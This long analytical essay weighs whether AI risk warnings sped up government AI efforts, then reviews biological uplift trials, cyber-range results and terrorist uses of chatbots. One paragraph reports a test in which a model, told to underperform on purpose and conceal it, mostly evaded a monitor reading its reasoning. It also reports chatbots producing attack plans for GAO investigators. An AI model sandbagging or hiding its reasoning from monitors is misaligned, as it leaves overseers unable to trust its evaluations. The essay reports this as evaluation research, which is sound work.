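Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, thinks a clash of this kind was bound to happen. In *Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal* (2026), Mock writes that campaigners told Washington for years that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Policymakers and journalists largely accepted this, Mock argues, and so gave up the argument for governing AI like any other technology. In Mock's view, the defence secretary then wanted the technology much as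 a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's advertisements all day wants a Happy Meal when driven past a McDonald's.

Mock also argues that campaigners assumed officials would weigh gains against risks, and so failed to plan for impulsiveness, bad faith and petty rivalry. Most formal models of a race make the same assumption about governments, so Mock's criticism counts against them too. An impulsive official could ignore a danger that a careful one would take into account, so even an accurate and balanced warning could be risky.

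Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, quotes Mock with approval. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who insisted AGI was near sped up the technology they wanted to slow, by giving AI companies free publicity and convincing the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He is more careful about the dispute itself, saying that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". Marcus does not oppose the campaigners' aims and wants much more work on AI safety, but he wants it to start from a realistic view of current systems.

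Neither writer cites an official who says the warnings persuaded him. This lack of testimony weakens Mock's argument less than it would weaken some versions of the backfire argument, because he describes a mood that officials absorbed over years and would not necessarily mention. But without testimony, his account rests mainly on how well it fits Hegseth's behaviour, and other explanations fit at least as well.

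One interpretation is that the Pentagon used the designation as leverage in a commercial negotiation. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the government took a measure meant to defend against foreign spies and used it on an American company because it disliked how contract talks were going. The San Francisco ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism is consistent with this interpretation.

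A gap in the law also made a clash likely. Congress has not decided how the armed forces may use AI, so procurement officers and companies settle it between themselves, which legal scholars call "regulation by contract" (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Any company that wanted limits would eventually have had to negotiate with a department that wanted none, whatever either believed about superintelligence.

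Governments also want AI for ordinary military uses. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget. The Pentagon would presumably spend more if it believed AI was a doomsday weapon. Scharre disputes that the United States and China are in an arms race over AI, and prefers to call it a competition to adopt the technology. He thinks armies gain more from learning to use a new weapon well than from getting it first.

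The result of the dispute also fits poorly with Mock and Marcus's argument. Marcus writes that governments have taken the technology "by force", but the Pentagon is removing Claude. He reports that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead, on looser terms. Officials who can replace one supplier with another seem to treat AI as important equipment rather than as a unique source of power over the future.

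The campaigners' influence may even have worked in the other direction here, since the company that refused to drop its limits was founded on their ideas about safety. Without the movement, there might have been no dispute, because no supplier would have objected. There might also have been no Claude, which is a point in Marcus's favor.

Both writers think the campaigners have greatly overestimated AI. That view has become much less plausible since they wrote. A month later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do. As models become more capable, officials have less need for anyone to tell them that AI is powerful.

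Marcus and Mock also say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more. The experiments measured public worry, not whether officials wanted to build or regulate AI. A similar experiment could test the backfire argument much more directly by showing officials a warning and then asking how they would divide a budget.

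### Oversight in Britain and Europe

Britain has responded to the same warnings by building up AISI, a government body that understands AI. AISI sometimes tests frontier models before their release and publishes much of what it finds. It has also given ministers bad news, including in a letter to Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models.

Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", rather than a faster British programme. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree on it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has been slower to regulate companies at home. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September 2026, but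 Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

Britain's restraint has been only partial. In January 2025 an earlier government adopted a plan to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, mainly for economic growth. Britain also has less to gain from racing. No British-owned company leads the field, and a prime minister who expects the country to lose a race may find it easy to propose rules for it. The American government has more to lose from slowing down because the United States is ahead.

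The European Union has gone further with binding rules. But the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, before the warnings of 2023, so those warnings can explain at most some of the later changes to it. Ferguson doubts that the law will have much effect, because Europe has only one significant AI developer, the French company Mistral.

### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

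In November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

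Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. He has a point about testing and risk assessments, which cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars comparatively little but could be a real burden on a small one. But the waiting period would slow whoever is ahead the most. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to suggest giving its competitors two or three months to catch up.

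The more serious objection is that China could catch up. If American companies waited two to three months and Chinese developers did not slow down, America's lead in hacking ability would shrink from between four and seven months to between one and five. A second wait would leave a lead of at most three months, and possibly none. The real loss would probably be smaller, because an American pause would also slow foreign developers who learn from American models. Still, the possible loss explains why a government that puts the lead first resists even a modest delay.

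In his plan, Amodei warns about losing control of AI and makes a specific request. So far the American government has neither granted the request nor treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Sacks replied that the people giving the warning should not be trusted.

### Which predictions hold

In the documents that explain their policy, American officials have not cited the warnings as a reason to speed up. The closest they come is the White House's remark that American models give a preview of what adversaries will have.

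There is less evidence for the prediction that governments would race to beat terrorists. Officials write about "malicious actors" when they discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they respond with testing and DNA screening. When they explain why America has to hurry, they talk about China and economic growth. Their support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with a race to get AI before terrorists do. Officials' private fears could differ from their public reasons, though, and a published action plan would be unlikely to mention a secret programme.

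The American government has plainly tried to speed up AI development since 2025, but most of the money comes from companies. Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years. At that rate, companies would spend the value of the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic in about an hour. Profit would explain this spending even without the warnings, and rivalry with China explains most of what the government has added through permits, federal land and lighter rules.

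A smaller effect is still possible. Years of hearing that AI would decide the future may have made some officials more eager for it, as Mock believes, and may have made the rivalry with China seem more urgent. Memoirs, internal memos or testimony could eventually reveal this, as Bush administration documents did for Iraq.

The American government has found it easier to promote its own AI than to restrain anyone's, as the backfire argument assumes. It gave the Genesis Mission deadlines measured in months. DNA screening arrived more than a year late, though almost nobody opposed it, and the review of new models became voluntary.

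## What trials and capability tests have found

The argument that AI has not been shown to help anyone kill on a large scale depends on what AI can help people do. A real attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce a weapon, deliver it and avoid arrest. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they test one part of the work at a time.

Suppose that a group has a 30% chance of getting through each of these five stages (an invented figure). Its chance of getting through all of them is

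0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

If AI doubles the group's chance at two of the stages, this becomes

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.97%

The group is four times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 99 times out of 100.

A small chance of success matters more when many groups try. If 100 such groups each made one attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 22% without AI and 62% with AI's help at two stages.

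Multiplying the chances of success at each stage assumes that the stages are independent. But a group that can produce a weapon is probably also good at planning, so a few groups may have a much higher chance of success than average, while most have almost none. Most trial participants do not resemble the members of those few groups.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a wet lab. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind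 and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is common in research. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

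The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, so the trial showed no uplift on this measure.

The AI group did better on most other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and a slightly lower one in assembling DNA. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the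 AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues combined these results by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is in that range, and the lower end would mean that AI reduces a novice's chance of success by about a quarter. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. The researchers did this analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks. They had not planned it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

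In the five-stage example, a 1.42-fold gain at two stages would double the chance of a successful attack, from 0.24% to 0.49%. The chance would be 1.7% at the top of the interval and 0.13% at the bottom. The trial is therefore compatible with AI multiplying that chance by seven or nearly halving it, although an effect in between is much more likely.

This uncertainty arises mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

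Forecasters made the same mistake. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, a 2.25-fold gain. That is just inside the 95% interval for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35), so the trial makes a gain that large unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

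The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, and they did each task separately, so the product of one didn't have to work in the next. A terrorist would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and connect the steps alone. But a terrorist could spend far longer than eight weeks on the work, and by late 2026 could use much better models.

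### Two smaller laboratory trials

Earlier pilot studies were too small to show much. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but with only ten people the difference could easily be luck, and wrong answers from the model slowed some AI users down.

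Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people carried out fairly basic laboratory procedures. The company found no uplift from Claude and was surprised that everyone did well, including the people who had only the internet.

Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. Hong and colleagues similarly found that more than half of the novices without AI managed to keep cells alive using websites and videos, though scientists usually learn this from a mentor. A trial that finds little uplift is therefore not always reassuring. The work may be too hard for novices even with AI, or they may already be able to learn it without AI.

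### Why better answers did not bring better laboratory work

AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

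A ratio this large is possible only if the people without AI do badly. If they got 10% of answers right, for example, the people with AI would get about 42%. A group that already got half right without AI could at most double its score.

The two trials measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the lowest plausible gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial is slightly above the highest plausible gain in the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

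In 2024, researchers at RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans written with a language model and those written with only the internet. An OpenAI trial with 50 biologists and 50 students that year found gains too small to rule out chance.

By 2025, models had improved and people using them wrote better plans. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

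Novices get less from AI in a laboratory partly because they don't know what to ask. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But experts wrote those questions and included in each one the details a model needed. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Even on computer-based tasks, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that they sometimes ignored or spoiled good answers.

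Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, though they gave good step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can spoil several days of work before anybody notices.

Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret them. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

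Some of these obstacles will probably shrink. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and prompt a novice for a photograph without being instructed to, and people are getting more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### People who already know biology

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that somebody with basic university biology could gain more from AI than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists already have the essential skills, so they would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

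Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much AI helped. But they could check this only for the task of keeping cells alive, and nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the trial provides almost no evidence about trained biologists.

Anthropic has tested people with doctorates in biology, but only in a written exercise. It published the results in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). Participants, who had no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

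The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. When the model worked by itself with extra software tools, it averaged 4.0 critical errors.

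With groups this small, some of the difference may be due to who happened to be in them. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. The conditions also differed slightly, since participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

A protocol with four critical errors fails just as surely as one with six, so the improvement may seem to have no practical value. But the chance of an error-free protocol can rise quickly as the average falls. Suppose that all 18 errors are equally likely and independent of each other:

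| Average number of critical errors | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |

Real errors are not independent, because a person who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong too. The percentages therefore only illustrate how several generations of models could each produce useless protocols before one produced a good one. Somebody would still have to carry out the protocol, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

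In a second trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without pointing out the problem. Overall, they rated the results about the same as those with earlier models.

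Specialists found the model more helpful. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, tried to use it for such a plan and rated its help on a scale of 0 to 4. The median score was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, the equivalent of consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Most of the experts produced plans that they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps would take substantial outside expertise.

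Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them suggested that people get this impression because they are worse at spotting a model's mistakes outside their own field. This is a problem for any study that asks users how helpful AI was. In Hong and colleagues' trial, where participants had to produce something that either worked or did not, the AI users became less confident in AI.

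Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023. This is a sensible way to measure how much AI has changed in total, but it exaggerates how much a new model helps someone who could use another recent model instead.

The most important gap in the evidence is that no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab. They are far fewer than novices, but they need much less help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, provides suggestive evidence in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It found that the OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help with work that could serve either good or harmful purposes, but that they still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement. A laboratory trial with experts would show whether such help makes experiments faster or more reliable.

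### What the companies conclude about their newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their best models may now help people with limited training make a known biological weapon. They also say their models fall short of a higher level, which concerns new weapons.

Anthropic's lower level covers people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached this level and could meaningfully help such a person make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but is not certain. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to organisations and people it has vetted. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the next version, still warns that people could misuse models of this class to create dangerous weapons.

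OpenAI is more tentative about the lower level, "High", which applies to models that can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI thinks laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tested Astra with four sets of questions about practical work and troubleshooting.

| What the questions test | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
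|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The benchmark for practical know-how is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. The other benchmarks are roughly the scores needed to beat 80% of the experts OpenAI compared.

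OpenAI says that Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on practical know-how only because the company counted refusals as correct answers. Counting them that way is a reasonable precaution, since somebody might get the model to answer, but it can also make a model trained to refuse more questions appear more capable.

OpenAI adds that laboratory trials may eventually change its conclusion. Astra passed none of the four tests for the higher level, "Critical", in which it had to predict things like how changing a protein would affect what it does.

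Astra's progress in biology was uneven. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version, it got the highest score SecureBio had seen on virology troubleshooting, according to OpenAI's system card. On another biology test it scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a third it scored six percentage points lower. Astra made clearer gains in computer-based work. Asked to rebuild six biological AI models from published papers, a version without safety training reached 83% of the originals' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

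The companies' conclusions differ from those of the largest laboratory trial, which found little uplift, partly because the companies are describing newer models. They also have to decide on safeguards before they have good evidence, and wrongly assuming that a model is harmless could do far more harm than wrongly assuming that it is dangerous. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift. Such decisions do not show that a novice can use a model to make a weapon, and nobody appears to have published a large wet-lab trial with models from 2026.

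MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, wants larger trials with people and independent risk assessments. It also notes that the newest automated test Anthropic used for the higher level seems to date from May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8.

The slow pace of studies is harder to fix. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in June 2025, one expert pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Hong and colleagues were quicker, publishing about six months after their trial ended, but by December 2026 the models their participants started with were at least 17 months old. METR argues that governments need more studies this thorough, which often take longer than the time companies leave between model releases.

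A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 85% to 69%. When the company also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that any of its biology scores are falsely low, but it makes a low score from a very capable model less reassuring than it used to be.

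### Hacking

Hacking tests are closer to the real activity, because a model attacks a simulated network, called a cyber range, much as it would attack a real one. On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy imitates a company's well-protected network. Both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run that AISI completed.

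AISI had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for hacking, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

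Taking over a network does not kill anybody by itself. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would have to choose a network that many lives depend on and do damage that people could not repair or work around in time. Hospitals can move patients and go back to paper records, and engineers can run some equipment by hand. AISI's test covers only the break-in, so even a perfect score would not show how often such attacks would cause deaths.

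The low cost matters because an attacker can afford to fail many times. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would cost about $3,400 in total and have an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on one network would probably alert its defenders, but an attacker could spread them across many networks. In a wet lab, a failed attempt can take days or weeks of work and use up more materials. Even with unlimited attempts, only nine of Hong and colleagues' 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

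## Attacks and weapons projects in which AI has been used

In a laboratory trial, researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't. After a real attack, nobody can rerun it without the AI. Investigators have to infer what would have happened from other evidence, such as the attacker's training, accomplices and reading. The number they would like to know is

deaths due to AI = deaths in the attack − deaths if the attacker had not had AI

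If an attacker consults a chatbot and then kills ten people, the chatbot's advice could have added anywhere from zero to ten deaths. It could also have reduced the death toll, if bad advice spoiled a bomb that would have killed more.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, moments before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Within a week, Las Vegas police announced that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing the attack. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. Livelsberger also had years of military training, so he could probably have prepared the attack using a search engine instead.

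In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors wrote in a criminal complaint that he had used an AI chat program to research explosions. They also accused Daniel Park of shipping explosive material to Bartkus. Park died in custody before trial.

That same month a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had written a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT, according to Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* His victims survived, and the manifesto can't have made much difference to how badly he hurt them.

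The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. In it, Thomas Renard and two colleagues report at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. They also describe the recent arrest in Montreal of a teenager whom police suspect of planning a school attack and allege may have used AI to do so. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) had already reported an increase in the use of AI in plots and attacks.

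Eleven plots in nearly two years is a small number. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report of the EU's police agency, lists 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 alone. Lone attackers or small groups using fairly simple methods were behind most of the attacks and plots. The two counts are not directly comparable, because ICCT includes plots that never became attacks and can count only cases where someone has disclosed the use of AI. The true number of plots involving AI is probably higher, since police do not always examine a suspect's chat records or publish what they find.

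A rise in the number of plots involving AI would not show uplift either. If the share of people who use a chatbot to plan things grew from 10% to 40%, the share of plotters who do so would probably also grow about fourfold, even if chatbots were useless to them. Eleven plots are far too few to compare attackers who used AI with similar attackers who did not.

Some of these attackers might once have had a human adviser. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore quoted in Inquirer, describes "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted would-be attackers over social media. He has seen chatbots take on new roles in attacks by individuals. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for an experienced planner, who knows what has worked before and can encourage a hesitant recruit. But people whom no terrorist group would trust can still use a chatbot, so if chatbots help individual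 attackers, they probably help the most isolated ones most.

### The Red Fort bombing

On November 10, 2025, a doctor called Umar un Nabi set off a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing himself and 11 other people and injuring 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) has charged ten people, including Nabi, and links them to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's branch in the region.

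The agency alleges that one of the ten, Jasir Bilal Wani, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive devices and rockets. It calls this the "democratisation of terror technology", according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, also counts the bombing as a case of AI assistance.

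It is less clear that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) reports that the group was also experimenting with rockets and drone-carried explosives to use against the security forces. Some of Wani's alleged research was for those projects, which played no part in the Delhi attack.

The group had plenty of help besides the chatbot. *Red Fort blast accused's device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA* (Kumar, 2026) reports that investigators found older extremist manuals on explosives. Several of the accused were medical professionals, and the group had built and tested devices over time. People with this much education, reading and practice could probably have made a car bomb without a chatbot, though it may have saved them time or prevented a mistake.

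Chance also affected the death toll. The agency says Nabi had chosen the Red Fort as a symbol of the Indian state but had not set a date, and that he panicked after police arrested several people in Srinagar. The number of people near the car when it exploded therefore had little to do with anything Wani had looked up. All of this is the prosecution's case, and a trial could change it. AI may have contributed to the bombing, but nobody has yet shown that any of the 11 victims would have lived if AI had not been used.

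### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of terrorists using AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. They described using AI throughout their operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The prevailing view had been that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda.

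The former fighters said they used AI before attacks to identify military equipment they had captured, repair weapons and improve explosive devices. They asked it for tactical advice during operations and used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

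Both of Boko Haram's main factions had set up special units to use AI. Ordinary fighters generally could not use it themselves, and passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, which sent back answers. Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, came to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, calls this use of AI "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". A group organised this way will not lose the skill when one member dies or leaves.

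Several facts make the main story credible. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and needed that time to build trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). She held 57 interviews, so she could go back to many of the same people. Former members of the two factions gave similar accounts, even though the factions are rivals.

The effect of AI on the group's attacks is much harder to establish. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that it enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Her interviewees did report practical gains. Some said the group's bombs had become more powerful. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had then learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

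If that is true, the gain could be large, because a group that needs a tenth of the fighters for an attack can attack more often. But a commander who has just lost 60 men has good reason to try smaller units anyway, and guerrilla fighters have used them for generations. The bombs may also have improved because of foreign trainers. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI reached the group by the same routes that had long brought it weapons skills and tactics. Fighters could not easily tell whether a bigger explosion was due to a trainer's help or the chatbot's.

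Even a small increase in the deadliness of each attack would matter in a group that attacks so often. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year and kills an average of ten people in each. If AI made every attack 10% deadlier, the average attack would kill 11 people, and another 100 people would die each year. No single attack would have to kill close to 100 people, so people could still argue that AI had not been shown to help anyone kill on a large scale.

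Some former members told Juelich that they were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group used AI for conventional weapons. The training they described took place between 2023 and 2025, so much of their experience was with models far weaker than those of late 2026. The study is therefore a better guide to how terrorists organise their use of AI than to what they could do with a current model.

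Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, also cites a test by GAO, which reported its results on November 18, 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when GAO investigators asked for them, including plans for mass-casualty bombings in American cities. The result suggests that an organised group could get help with planning from several companies' chatbots, but Boko Haram already had experience carrying out attacks and may not have been held back by planning.

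### The missile project in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia that controls much of northern Yemen.

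The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Its members directed several copies of the model at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because the cell's members returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service.

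AI played a larger role here than in the chatbot cases, since Claude wrote part of the weapon's software. But Anthropic writes that the people in its weapons design cases already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it. The Houthis had also fired long-range missiles at Israel before this project, with Iranian help. AI could help them design more of a missile themselves, which would make them less dependent on Iranian engineers and harder to stop by intercepting shipments.

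One failed test is weak evidence that the project would have kept failing. Engineers expect to lose rockets during development, and an AI model might quickly diagnose each failure. Anthropic closed the accounts it could link to the cell, but the cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Anthropic could see little of the wider programme because it had access only to the group's conversations with Claude.

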